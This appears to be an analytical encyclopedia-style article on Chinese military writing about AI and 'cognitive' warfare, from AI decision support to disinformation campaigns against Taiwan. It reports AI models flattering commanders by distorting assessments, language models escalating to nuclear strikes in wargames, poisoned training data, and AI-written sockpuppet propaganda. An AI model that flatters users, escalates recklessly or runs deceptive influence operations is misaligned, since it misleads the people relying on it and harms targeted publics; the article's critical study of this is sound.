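# Cognition-centric warfare in Chinese military thinking about AI

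## What cognition-centric warfare means and where the idea came from

Cognition-centric warfare (认知中心战) is the idea that victory in war depends on how well and how quickly each side understands and decides. It is part of a body of writing by theorists of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, about how artificial intelligence will change war. They argue that AI moves the centre of the contest from networks and information to the minds that have to make sense of them.

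The idea has two versions. In the first, commanders use AI to understand the battlefield and make better and faster decisions than the enemy. In the second, the aim is to change what opposing commanders, soldiers or whole populations perceive, believe and are willing to do. The two can support each other, since a deceived enemy also decides badly. But they need different tools, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because an army with excellent battle-planning software might still be bad at persuading people in Taipei.

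"Cognition-centric warfare" is a label for this line of argument, and the PLA has not adopted it as doctrine. Even the much more common term "cognitive warfare" has no agreed meaning, as Small Wars Journal noted in *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025).

### American beginnings

The "-centric" in the name echoes network-centric warfare, a US concept of the 1990s and 2000s. Congress described that concept as linking sensors, communications and weapons in one grid, so that information flows freely to the people fighting and those directing them. *Network Centric Warfare* (2001), a Department of Defense report ordered by Congress, contrasted this with a "platform-centric" force, roughly a collection of ships, aircraft and tanks that each fight using what their own crews know.

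The department's leading example was a US Air Force project of the 1990s. F-15C fighter pilots whose data links let them share a picture of the sky raised their kill ratios 2.6-fold, across engagements from one against one to eight against sixteen. That is a large effect, but air combat depends heavily on seeing the enemy first, and a land campaign might gain less. The department itself warned Congress not to mistake the concept for a finished capability, as Nextgov reported in *Network warfare making progress* (2001).

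Proponents expected shared awareness to produce superior decisions, as Wilson (2007) explained in *Network Centric Operations*, a briefing for Congress. The Department of Defense was more careful in its 2001 report. It defined "decision superiority" as the ability to reach better decisions and carry them out faster than an opponent can react, and added that better information does not automatically produce this ability. Training, experience, suitable organization and good command tools are also needed. The department quoted a battalion commander, fresh from an Army exercise, who wanted to see the platoons and not "all the things on the battlefield", and praised the new digital picture for that reason. Chinese theorists later built a good deal on this distinction between having information and knowing what to do with it.

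The same report divided war into three domains. The blog The Information Processor reproduces the department's fuller definitions in *Implementation of Network-Centric War (NCW)* (2006). The physical domain is the easiest to measure, so armies have traditionally measured combat power there. The information domain is where people create, manipulate and share information, and it includes sensors and the channels that carry a commander's orders. The cognitive domain is in the mind of the warfighter. *Cognitive Domain Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2019) credits the 2001 report with introducing this third domain. The report also uses the phrase "cognitive domain operations" in connection with commanders' decisions. The PLA now uses the same term (认知域作战) much more broadly, for efforts to shape what opponents perceive, believe and decide, in peace as well as war.

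The wider meaning depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the cognitive domain. By 2005 the Pentagon had added a fourth, social domain for a society's culture, values, attitudes and beliefs. Naganuma (2025), in *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴*, a study of PLA writing on the cognitive domain published in a journal of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, points out that much of what people now call "cognitive" belonged to the social domain in that scheme. Putting the cognitive domain at the centre of war is a claim about command if the domain covers only soldiers' minds, but the second version of the idea also fits if the domain includes the beliefs of a whole society.

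The idea also draws on another American concept, the OODA loop, developed by US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A fighter observes (a blip appears on the radar), orients (it is probably hostile, and it is turning), decides (fire now or wait) and acts, and the result starts the cycle again. A side that completes the loop faster keeps changing the situation before the other has made sense of it. Naganuma writes that American research from the 1990s onwards looked for ways both to break the enemy's cycle and to protect one's own. The loop therefore suits both the version of cognition-centric warfare that aims to shorten one's own loop and the version that aims to corrupt the enemy's.

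PLA authors adopted the loop and gave figures for how long it took in different wars. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021), the PLA's official newspaper, wrote that the cycle had lasted about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003, and close to real time in the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020. The trend is plausible, but the measurements are shaky. The last one refers to drones that find a target and strike it themselves, a far smaller task than taking a campaign headquarters through all four steps.

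### Three kinds of war, three spaces

PLA theory divides military history into "forms of war". Hsieh (2020), in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, an article in a Taiwanese air force journal, lists five: cold-weapon, firearm, mechanized, informatized (信息化) and intelligentized (智能化) warfare. Tanks, ships and aircraft dominate mechanized warfare, while information systems and networks dominate informatized warfare. Intelligentized warfare is the form that the PLA expects AI to bring.

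Bassler and Noon (2021) write in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that the PLA drew its lessons about mechanized war from the Second World War and its lessons about networked, or informatized, war from American operations in the Gulf in 1991. Chinese theorists hold that mechanized war centered on physical space and informatized war on information space. They expect intelligentized war to center on a "cognitive space," where complex thinking and effective decisions bring an advantage. Bassler and Noon stress that these theorists' writings are not authoritative.

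A contributor to PLA Daily (2020) described the shift from the second era, informatized war, to the third, intelligentized war, as a change from "people in the loop" to "data in the loop". In this account, the outcome of informatized war depends mainly on human intelligence and the capacity of information systems. With data in the loop, the two sides first fight over control of data. This claim differs somewhat from the one about cognitive space, although both describe the same transition.

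The term "cognition-centric" warfare is best read as a claim about what an army is short of. An army whose units cannot communicate with each other is short of information, and linking them brings a large gain. Once they are linked and the sensors collect more than any staff can read, another sensor adds little. The army is then short of judgment, because someone or something has to decide which information matters and what it shows about the enemy's intentions.

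In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding the change in ways of cognition in intelligentized war"), published in PLA Daily in November 2026, Zhang and Meng (2026) argue that war is to some extent a contest between ways of understanding. They write that commanders used to piece together incomplete reports like a jigsaw and wanted as much information as possible. Now that commanders have too much information, their main task becomes stripping out noise. Zhang and Meng describe this as a change from addition to subtraction.

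Cognition-centric warfare still depends on networks. Zhang and Meng expect soldiers, drones and command posts each to do some of the understanding, so that if the enemy destroys one headquarters, the rest can keep a basic cycle going. They can do this only if they stay connected and keep sharing what they know. Both sides therefore need a network, but having one is not enough to win.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that information will be plentiful. Commanders will have a surplus only while their communication links hold, and a capable enemy will jam or cut those links and use deception. Against such an enemy, a commander may again have to piece together a picture from fragments. Zhang and Meng treat abundant information as a settled feature of future war, but they cite no battle in which both sides had plenty of information and judgment decided the result.

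"Cognition" here means more than computation. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战*, published in PLA Daily in December 2026, credits algorithms with fast calculation and pattern recognition, but reserves for people the understanding of complex situations, value judgments and final responsibility. The first version of the idea therefore includes the problem of how to divide work between commander and machine.

### The eras overlap

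PLA writers do not consistently follow the series of three wars and three spaces. In April 2020 Qi Jianguo, a former deputy chief of staff of the PLA, wrote in PLA Daily (2020) that control of the sea, air and land dominated the battlefield in the mechanized age. For the informatized age he listed control of information, cognition and intelligence together. His subject was "informatized war characterized by intelligentization", and he gave cognition no era of its own. He had the second version at least partly in mind, since he added that whoever controls an opponent's cognitive domain can subdue that opponent without fighting.

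The cognitive domain entered PLA writing well before the present interest in AI. In August 2003, two years after the American report, PLA Daily ran an article on the cognitive domain of *informatized* war. According to Naganuma, its author, Chen Bingyan, discussed network-centric warfare and divided cognitive superiority into perception, knowledge, psychology and the decisions they support, a classification that PLA authors still use. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that early PLA work of this kind dealt largely with how commanders think and decide in wartime. This work later expanded to cover whole publics, as the PLA began to worry about social media.

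This chronology makes it less likely that AI created the idea, though AI may well have made it more urgent. The view that the outcome of wars depends on perception and decision-making was already in print when the PLA was mainly concerned with networking its units.

Definitions of intelligentized war also disagree about what is central to it. China Brief's *A Smarter Battlefield?*, by Brent Eastwood, translates a definition of "intelligent operations" that the state news agency Xinhua published in March 2018. The definition puts AI at the core of these operations, and the first accompanying slogan is "system intelligence is central". The Chinese, 制智为要, is closer to "control of intelligence is what counts". In both translations, the central word is intelligence (智), not cognition (认知). But two PLA theorists of the same period, Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, described future operations as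 "cognitive confrontation", in which each side tries to understand faster and better while damaging the other's understanding, so their phrase covers both versions of the idea. Beauchamp-Mustafaga treats "control of intelligence" as another name for "mind superiority" (制脑权), the goal of shaping or controlling how an enemy thinks. The terms are used so loosely that a reader cannot tell from the word alone which version an author means.

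Some Chinese scholars doubt that there is a new era of warfare. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, Jia and Wang (2020), civilian academics in Beijing, define current AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules. They argue that it makes an informatized force's individual units more capable and its unmanned units cheaper, makes its network structure less centralized and harder to destroy, and speeds up its decision process, Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop. They conclude that these changes lead to informatized war built on intelligent units.

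A contributor to the PLA's newspaper had made a similar argument the year before, proposing a test for whether war has taken a new form (PLA Daily, 2019). Weapons technology must first change qualitatively, and then so must the way forces are organized and fight. By that standard, war in 2019 was entering the advanced stage of its informatized form, with intelligentized features increasingly visible.

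### What standing the terms have

Articles in PLA Daily pass through editors and censors, so they show what officers may argue in public, but they are not doctrine. Evidence of a term's official standing has to come from government documents and the PLA's own reference works, which treat the terms very differently.

"Intelligentized warfare" is the best-established term. It appears in China's defence white paper of July 2019, and Takagi, in *New Tech, New Concepts*, dates the government's first mention of the concept to that year. More than two years later, Bassler and Noon wrote that the PLA had still not adopted a definition.

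Naganuma observes that that white paper does not mention cognitive operations. Official support for them since then has been mostly indirect. In October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that forces for new domains should make up a larger share of China's combat power, and some months later a PLA Daily author explained that these domains include the cognitive one. In October 2023 the Party organization of the state broadcaster called for a stronger ability to win "cognitive war". Naganuma describes this as a rare public use of the term by a Party or government body, though the broadcaster is not part of the military. In July 2026 *Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2026) presented China as still exploring whether to give cognitive effects a larger place in its vision of war.

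The most recent evidence is the PLA's new dictionary of military terms (军语), which replaces the 2011 edition. Kang and Jia (2026), in *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向*, reported on 29 November 2026 that the PLA was issuing it to all its forces and that more than 80% of the content was new or revised. The additions they named include "unmanned swarm saturation attack" and "bionic robot technology". They reported no term from the cognitive domain and none containing "intelligentized". Their article uses the word for cognition in its everyday sense of "understanding", as in giving the whole army a common understanding of operations.

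This is weak evidence that the dictionary leaves out cognitive terms. Kang and Jia list only a handful of entries from a work that has a general part, parts for each service and several specialist parts, so it may well include cognitive terms elsewhere. The dictionary's stated purpose is better evidence of official thinking. An expert from the Academy of Military Sciences who helped to compile it told Kang and Jia that it suits the basic needs of future joint operations "under informatized conditions", which is still the official frame seven years after the white paper.

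The phrase "cognition-centric warfare" is less well attested than any of these. Web and news searches found no text that uses 认知中心战 or the looser 以认知为中心 ("centred on cognition"), and the earliest use has not been traced. Zhang and Meng come as close to the thesis as anyone in the PLA's press, but they wrote only of a change in "ways of cognition" (认知方式).

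## The argument for understanding and deciding faster with AI

Zhang and Meng's article of November 2026 makes the fullest recent case for the first version of the idea. It starts from the claim that a human brain can take in only so much information. In the traditional arrangement, each level of command summarizes reports and passes them up to a single commander, who weighs them. A staff helps, but Zhang and Meng regard it as a limited extension of the commander's experience. When there are more reports than the commander can take in, judgment suffers.

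### From one mind to a team

Zhang and Meng's first step is therefore to give software part of the work of understanding the situation. Within seconds, it compares signals from radios, radars and computer networks and draws a map of the situation that no human could assemble alone. It might, for instance, identify an opposing commander's personal style of directing troops from a mass of communications data. People remain responsible for strategic judgment, weighing values and creative thought. Zhang and Meng summarise this division of labour as the human brain making qualitative judgments and the machine making quantitative ones (人脑定性、机器定量).

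Zhang and Meng also propose giving the team a shared database of past wars, exercises and operations short of war, which a commander could search for comparable cases using a large AI model. A good commander's intuition is hard to write down, so armies have passed much of it from master to apprentice. With the database, the art of command would accumulate as a resource instead of depending on the sudden insight of a few gifted people.

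This second proposal is less sound than the first because wars are few and differ from one another, whereas signals arrive by the million. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so most of its own entries would come from exercises in which other Chinese officers play the enemy.

### Filtering and playing the odds

Next, Zhang and Meng want software to filter out noise by scoring each report for reliability and freshness, looking for anomalies, and giving the commander a ranked selection instead of raw data. The software would also find correlations that people miss. Zhang and Meng describe this as a move from what a person can understand (看得懂) to what a machine can work out (算得出), and they imagine the result as a constantly updated "battlefield movie" with probabilities attached.

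They do not discuss the risks of this approach. A commander who cannot follow a correlation cannot check it, and a filter discards material before anyone has looked at it. If the enemy makes the signs of real preparations look like noise, a well-tuned filter will remove them.

Chinese engineers have built at least one system of this kind. According to CW Pakistan, a team at the National University of Defense Technology combined language models with battlefield data to show commanders where the dangers are and what information they still lack. Showing commanders what they lack would partly address the worry about filters. The team tested the system in a simulated beach landing against five specialists with an average of 12 years' service, which is a small trial.

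Zhang and Meng argue that an experienced commander can usually pick the best of several plans when there are few variables, but that with very many, the best plan keeps changing while the staff looks for it. They therefore tell commanders to stop looking for the best plan and accept a "satisfactory solution" (满意解). The software lists the possible plans and estimates the odds and cost of each, and the commander picks the most adaptable one.

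Zhang and Meng treat the enemy's intentions in the same way. Suppose the software puts the chance of an attack from the north at 60% and from the south at 40%. A commander who wants certainty will send everything north, while one who thinks in odds will keep a reserve within reach of the south. They hold that the side that estimates such odds more precisely, and stays calmer when placing its forces under uncertainty, has the cognitive advantage.

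This is probably the best part of their case. Sensible commanders hedge anyway, and a staff that records its forecasts as numbers can later check how accurate they were. But it is hard to produce a reliable estimate like the 60%. Zhang and Meng mention reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. For a war that has not happened yet, the program has to train in simulations against a simulated enemy. A real enemy who guesses what the model predicts can attack from the south instead.

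### Speed along the whole loop

In an earlier PLA Daily article on "data in the loop", published in February 2020, Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng organized the argument around the OODA loop. They wrote that an army observes better with more data, orients better with more computing power and decides better with better algorithms. To act, it needs weapons that can receive plans and corrections directly from the same system. Li and Zhao wanted to run this loop so efficiently that the enemy would get stuck repeatedly observing and orienting and never reach a decision.

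They also wanted to collect practically everything, from satellite images to underwater soundings. Collecting that much tends to produce the surplus that Zhang and Meng now want to filter.

Major General Zhu Xiaoqian (the spelling is a transliteration from Ukrainian) heads the PLA's Army Engineering University and wrote in *China Military Science*, a leading Chinese military journal, in the summer of 2026. According to the Ukrainian site Internetua, which relays a Bloomberg report, Zhu expects cognitive warfare to form the core of advanced combat capability, in contrast to the traditional physical domain. In Zhu's view, AI should put the PLA ahead of an opponent in situational awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare.

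That is nearly the thesis of cognition-centric warfare, though it covers both versions at once and the wording has passed through two translations. Zhu also differs from Zhang and Meng in wanting algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Zhang and Meng advise commanders to stop seeking the optimal plan and to leave strategic judgment to people. In a second article in the same journal, researchers at Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology take a position closer to Zhang and Meng's, in which algorithms help commanders process information and draw up their own plans.

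An army can also gain time by slowing the enemy down. In July 2026 He Yang, Xu Kun and Liu Xueyong argued in PLA Daily that the point of attacking a command post is to stop the enemy's forces from making decisions, and that destroying the site is only one way to do that. Modern command posts are scattered and move often, so blasting a wide area wastes effort. They would judge an attack by how far it stops the enemy from passing information, making decisions and sending orders. They also want their own side to get from detection to attack faster by running steps in parallel, because each approval that waits for another gives the enemy time to move, fall silent or set up a decoy.

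All this belongs to the first version of the idea, since it damages the enemy's ability to decide without trying to change beliefs. The obvious counter is the spread-out command that Zhang and Meng recommend. He, Xu and Liu also expect each side's software to learn from the other's moves. If both armies follow this advice, the advantage may be short-lived.

### What speed buys

A hypothetical example shows why theorists care so much about the length of the loop. An enemy missile launcher moves every 30 minutes. One army needs 45 minutes to get from a sighting to a decision, so the launcher has always left by the time it decides. A second army needs 10 minutes, so it decides in time if it spots the launcher within 20 minutes of the launcher's arrival at a site. Over six hours, the faster army makes 36 decisions and the slower one makes 8.

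Now suppose that deciding faster makes an army less accurate. The fast army gets 20% of its decisions wrong and the slow army 10%, so the fast army makes about 7 errors and the slow army about 1. If the fast army always spots the launcher early enough, it still makes about 29 correct decisions in time, while the slow army makes none because its decisions all come too late.

Deciding faster helps only if judgment stays good enough for the added successes to outweigh the added errors. The fast army gains 28.8 successes for 6.4 additional errors, so it comes out ahead as long as an error does less than 4.5 times as much harm as a success does good. Wasting a missile on a decoy probably falls below that threshold, but hitting a hospital does not.

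The averages also don't show how errors cluster. Software that mistakes a decoy for a real target once may well do it again several times within minutes. A slower staff has time to ask why the first strike had no effect.

### A new kind of fog

PLA authors have also raised versions of this problem. The most prominent are Rong and Hu (2025), who do so in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a PLA Daily article on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. Both work at the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. Hu was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, so their criticism does not come from a distrust of computers.

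Rong and Hu accept that AGI would make fewer mistakes than people and would improve intelligence. But they argue that its workings are opaque, its behaviour is hard to predict, and nobody has experience using it in war. It could therefore surround commanders with an "artificial intelligence fog" thicker than the old fog of war. Precise predictions might also make leaders overconfident and lead them to take desperate gambles. And if AGI favours the attacker, striking first becomes the best defence, which makes war more likely. As a warning, they cite wargames in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks.

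They were writing about a more powerful technology than the planning tools that Zhang and Meng describe, and their argument about striking first depends on that power. Their points about opacity and overconfidence also apply reasonably well to the planning tools. Zhang and Meng partly answer the point about overconfidence, since a commander who sees "60% north" can tell that the forecast may be wrong. But this helps only if the percentages are reliable, and a poorly founded 60% may do more harm than admitting that the answer is unknown.

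Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng offered a more practical answer to AI's opacity in PLA Daily in November 2026. They concede that even developers cannot fully see how an AI system reaches its results, so an army may not notice a misjudgment in time or be able to say who is responsible for it. They want every system to be tested for stability before it enters service and designed so that people can trace how it produced a plan. They also want humans to review its output at certain points in the decision chain, and questions to pass automatically to a person when the system's confidence is low.

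These precautions are sensible, but the last one fails when the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence, which an enemy will try to cause. An earlier study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that Chinese experts were worried about inputs designed to fool AI systems. Sheng, Liang and Song themselves list poisoned training data and sensor deception among the dangers, and add that one failure could spread quickly through a closely connected force.

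Human review also uses up the time that AI was supposed to save. In the invented example, a 15-minute review would lengthen the 10-minute cycle to 25 minutes. In six hours, the fast army would make 14 decisions instead of 36. It would also have to spot the launcher within five minutes of its arrival.

### The machine that agrees

In June 2026, a PLA Daily article raised a different objection, warning that AI models tend to cater to their users, even endorsing blatant errors (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). The article attributed this to how developers train models, including with human feedback. In a headquarters, such a model might confirm a choice the commander has already made by distorting its assessment and leaving out alternatives. The article called this a "systemic erosion" of the chain of understanding and of the quality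 of command decisions.

A central part of Zhang and Meng's case is their promise that a commander can give the machine a first intuition and get back the opposite advice, or a plan that no one had considered. A sycophantic model would instead return the intuition with better arguments for it, and the commander would mistake this for independent agreement.

Zhang and Meng do not address the problem, and the human checks that Sheng, Liang and Song propose would do little to fix it, because the human is the source of the bias. Staff could ask the model for an assessment before entering anything that reveals what the commander prefers. That might help with a single question, though perhaps less over months of use.

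### Who decides

PLA writers usually answer such doubts by insisting that AI will not replace the commander. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted PLA Daily articles that explicitly give a human commander the final decision over AI-enabled operations, or responsibility for that decision. They rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The count relies on keywords, so it measures how common the formula is. Most of the rise is due to articles linking AI to command, which roughly tripled over the same years. Still, PLA Daily has kept repeating the formula as enthusiasm for AI has grown.

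The main reason these articles give is that only a human can bear the risks of war and answer for the result. Better software does not weaken this argument, because even a machine that plans brilliantly cannot be held to account. A Defence Ministry spokesperson took a similar position in March 2026, calling for human control of all relevant weapon systems, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Researchers at Rong and Hu's college have built a "virtual commander" and given it supreme command, but only in computer war games, and they keep it inside a laboratory, as Stephen Chen (2024) reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

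Below the level of supreme command, the position is looser. Iida (2022), in *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, describes a 2019 proposal by Yuan Yun and colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, which divides authority by level:

| Level | Role for AI | Role for people |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical, such as air and missile defence | Holds command authority, because human reactions are too slow | Take direct command in politically sensitive or complex cases |
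| Campaign, such as planning and allocating resources | Receives part of the authority | Keep the rest |
| Strategic, such as starting and ending combat | Assists only | Keep the final decision |

Li Minghai of the National Defense University went further, according to Iida, and expected that advances in neural networks might one day allow decisions with no human involvement. Sheng, Liang and Song also foresee people moving from approving each step to supervising and intervening, and possibly to letting systems run without them. They still want humans to remain the final arbiters, but they do not explain how someone outside the loop can do that. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* reports that the PLA is asking suppliers for decision-support software for both tactical and strategic use.

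The formula about final authority therefore does not guarantee that an officer exercises judgment. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation every ten minutes for six hours has final authority on paper, but whether that officer is judging the recommendations depends on how much time and independent information are available for each approval. The PLA articles contain little about either.

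Lim mainly argues that Xi Jinping is testing the formula. In January 2026 China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, whom Lim describes as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. That left only Xi and a career discipline inspector on the seven-seat Central Military Commission. The PLA's newspaper was insisting that experienced commanders are irreplaceable just as Xi was removing them and the PLA was spending heavily on AI. Lim interprets the purges as distrust of human commanders, and the turn to AI as a hope that machines can make up for them.

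The removals are documented, but Lim infers the motive. The PLA was writing enthusiastically about AI well before these purges, and an army may want decision software whether or not its leader trusts the generals. Lim acknowledges that the reasons for the two men's removal are still uncertain.

Lim's more damaging point is that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report that all is well, and software that learns from their reports will learn any falsehoods in them. Lim found about 340 PLA Daily articles that connect AI with the quality or handling of data, and a growing number that mention fabricated data, but none that connect political pressure on officers to the data that military AI would use. Lim notes that this may only mean nobody can print such a thing. The leadership does know about the false reports, since regulations issued at the end of 2025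 warn against "fabricated training results".

Lim has not shown that bad reports have already spoiled any particular system. But Zhang and Meng's shared memory is directly exposed to the risk, because they want to store exercise records in it, among other things. Lim also notes that the risk is much lower for software that works mainly from sensors. A program that looks for a launcher in satellite images does not depend on what a frightened officer writes, unlike one that tells a commander which brigades are ready to fight.

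## The argument for acting on the enemy's mind

Armies usually give up before they run out of soldiers or ammunition. A garrison surrenders when its commander decides that holding out is pointless, and shelling it matters largely because it leads to that decision. Advocates of cognitive domain operations argue that an army that could bring about the decision directly would need little or no force.

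Naganuma found that contributors to PLA Daily wanted to make an opponent submit without a fight, or to make victory certain after a small one. In October 2022, Liu Shuguang described a method there in which one side selects and processes information to influence judgments, change how people see events and win them over, until the real situation turns in its favour. Other contributors hoped to break an army's morale, mislead its commanders or turn citizens against their government.

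PLA authors don't necessarily expect words to do all this alone. A definition that the newspaper printed in 2015 describes combining physical action, information and cognitive effects to gain control over what people, organizations and states want and think. This form of the argument is easier to defend, because a besieged commander who gives up is responding to real losses, whereas a message that the position is hopeless is only a claim, which the commander can often check. Persuasion added to a credible threat might well shorten a war, but it is much less clear that persuasion can replace the threat.

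### Zeng Huafeng's theory

Zeng Huafeng of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology developed the most ambitious version of this argument. In a 2017 PLA Daily article, Zeng and Zhu Xueling defined "cognitive space" as the area where feelings, perception, understanding, beliefs and values exist, and where people make decisions through reasoning. Beauchamp-Mustafaga reports that it includes intangibles such as leadership, morale, training and public opinion. Much of this repeats the Pentagon's description of the cognitive domain, which concerned the mind of a soldier. Zeng and Zhu went further and wanted to use information and popular culture as weapons to change a whole country's values, traditions and social system.

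In a 2014 interview Zeng had named four ways to win "mind superiority":

- "Perception manipulation" uses propaganda narratives to steer how people interpret events.
- "Cutting off historical memory" loosens a society's hold on its past, so that it becomes open to new values.
- "Changing the paradigm of thinking" aims at elites and their ideology.
- "Deconstructing symbols" attacks the things on which a national identity rests.

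Only perception manipulation could plausibly work within the weeks of a military crisis. The other approaches would take years, perhaps a generation, which makes them more suited to political struggle than to fighting a war.

The 2017 article took American psychological operations against the Soviet Union as its model. That precedent is shaky because the Soviet Union had many other troubles, and it is hard to say how much the propaganda contributed. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that Zeng's early work with Shi Haiming was defensive. Chinese leaders believed that the United States had used social media to start revolutions against authoritarian governments, and the PLA worried about China's exposure before it took up the offensive uses. The PLA's confidence in the method therefore comes partly from fear of what others had supposedly done with it, and less from its own successes.

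### What AI might add

In 2018 engineers at Base 311, the PLA's leading psychological warfare unit, complained that the PLA had done little research on equipment for operations on the main social networks. They wanted better data analysis, language processing and machine learning. The following year, an article with co-authors from the same base proposed replacing "sockpuppets", false online identities used for deception, with software that would write posts, adapt them and choose when and how to publish them.

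AI promises to make such work cheaper and to fit each message to its reader. It could also help operators write like locals. A PLA graduate student advised in 2017 that posts aimed at Taiwan should sound local, because mainland phrasing is "very easy to spot". Naganuma expects Chinese operations to become considerably harder to counter if generative AI solves this language problem. That seems right, since language models are best at fluent writing.

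Documents leaked from the Chinese company GoLaxy give some idea of what customers can buy. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026), GoLaxy says that its system collects information on particular social media users and produces targeted content in real time. A month before Taiwan's January 2024 presidential election, the company recommended messages that would exploit divisions in Taiwanese opinion. It also claims to have "already produced certain political effects", but it has a commercial incentive to say so, and the claim includes no example of a changed vote.

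### Coercing leaders

A campaign against a government might need to sway far fewer people than one against a public. Pang Hongliang, a Chinese strategist who has written about intelligentized warfare since 2004, described a hypothetical example, which Takagi retold in 2022. A tiny robot, perhaps disguised as a small animal, enters the rooms of a president, legislator or senior commander. At the right moment, it threatens the target or the target's family and projects text, voice or images to convey the demands. Meanwhile, false stories discredit the government so that the public will accept the change of policy when the leader gives in.

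Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, said this was not an official Chinese plan. The plan also has problems that better robots would not solve. A threatened president can tell the security services, and colleagues can replace a leader whose orders suddenly make no sense. If the plot were discovered, it would probably make the country more determined to resist the attacker, so Pang also needs the propaganda campaign, and the plan still depends on mass persuasion.

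Deceiving leaders is a more modest and more realistic aim. In 2011, researchers at Zeng's university proposed imitating the voices of national leaders and battlefield commanders to mislead an enemy's decision-makers. Kolton and Maa (2026) point out in *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* that criminals in Taiwan already use fake voice recordings against ordinary people. A headquarters can protect itself by confirming orders over a second channel, though that takes time. But a commander who is fooled by a fake order makes a bad decision while still having the will to fight, so successful deception would be evidence for the first version of cognition-centric warfare.

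### The brain as an organ

Some PLA authors want to act directly on the biology that produces beliefs. In 2017 Major General He Fuchu, a genomics specialist who became vice president of the Academy of Military Sciences, forecast that "the human brain will become a new combat space". He also expected weapons that would interfere with and control people's consciousness.

Most of the research that Kania (2020) describes in *Minds at War* serves purposes other than acting on an enemy's mind. A team at the National University of Defense Technology had spent more than 20 years on brain-computer interfaces, and its members could use electrical signals from the brain to operate a robot or drive a vehicle. Military medical researchers had put implants in macaques to record neural information. Other work aimed to keep soldiers alert, for instance with the drug modafinil. A person who steers a vehicle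 by brain signals wears the equipment and tries to make it work, whereas an enemy officer would do neither.

Another group at the same university did write about attack, proposing in a 2018 article to use light, electromagnetic waves and microwaves to cause confusion or even hallucinations. Beauchamp-Mustafaga saw signs that China might already be deploying such weapons, citing American accusations that it had pointed lasers at pilots near its base in Djibouti, and unexplained illnesses among US consular staff in Guangzhou. Both examples are weak evidence, because dazzling a pilot with a laser affects sight rather than beliefs and, as Beauchamp-Mustafaga noted, no one had blamed a specific country for the illnesses.

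Landoni's Italian research note, *Winning Without Fighting, Revisited* (July 2026), argues that these ideas have moved from the margins of the PLA towards the centre, with more military universities and state laboratories now working on them with public money. Some of this research is on "cognitive modelling", which tries to simulate how a particular target perceives, remembers and decides, so that planners can estimate a message's effect before sending it. But Landoni warns against treating speculative concepts as operational capabilities, and cites a RAND study that describes China's actual abilities in this field as uncertain and possibly limited. Naganuma found doubt inside the PLA too, citing a PLA Daily contributor who argued in 2021 that military uses of brain science would be hard to achieve soon. The funding shows that China takes the idea seriously, but nobody has publicly demonstrated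 a device that changes an unwilling person's decisions from a distance.

Most PLA authors seem to have more conventional aims. Takagi's *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (2026) examined military-theory essays that PLA Daily published in 2023 and 2024. The essays focused mainly on practical uses of AI, such as situational awareness, decision support and unmanned weapons. When they discussed cognitive domain operations, they dealt mainly with mass persuasion rather than decisive psychological collapse. Takagi concluded that intimidating elites and manipulating senior decision-makers remain largely theoretical. Newspaper essays would not reveal a secret programme, so they are better evidence of what the PLA is thinking about than of everything it can do. Still, the emphasis has changed markedly since 2022, when Takagi described direct control of the enemy's will as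 the core of intelligentized warfare.

### The Pelosi visit

If mass persuasion is the main business, Taiwan is the place to look for results. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, and the PLA answered with large exercises around it. Taiwan's defence ministry collected 272 items of what it called controversial information from the Chinese side between 1 August and midday on 8 August. Naganuma reproduces its count:

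| Apparent purpose | Before the exercises | During the exercises | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Create an expectation of unification by force | 13 | 78 | 91 |
| Attack the government's authority | 12 | 39 | 51 |
| Disturb military and civilian morale | 6 | 124 | 130 |
| All items | 31 | 241 | 272 |

When the exercises began on 4 August, the number of items rose from about 10 a day to more than 50, and the share about morale rose from about a fifth to half. One would expect this pattern from a force that coordinates its messages with its ships and missiles, but excited private users might produce a similar one, and most of the senders were anonymous.

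A false report that Beijing would evacuate Chinese citizens from Taiwan by 8 August suggested that an invasion was close. A forged document appeared to show that a Taiwanese agency had paid American lobbyists about $3 million in connection with the visit. The PLA's Eastern Theater Command itself published a photograph of a Chinese sailor watching a Taiwanese frigate, apparently close to Taiwan's coast. Taiwanese fact-checkers found signs that the picture was a composite or had been altered.

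Naganuma concludes that cognitive domain operations have moved from theory into practice, and the theatre command's photograph supports this fairly well. But differences between mainland and Taiwanese usage exposed the operation. The ministry also counted only messages, so its table does not show how many people saw them, how many believed them, or whether any soldier became less willing to fight.

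### More messages, unknown effects

The same gap runs through Taiwan's later figures. In January 2026 its National Security Bureau, the island's top intelligence agency, published an analysis of Chinese cognitive warfare in 2025. The Taipei Times (2026) gives the main counts:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fake accounts identified | 28,216 | 45,590 | +62% |
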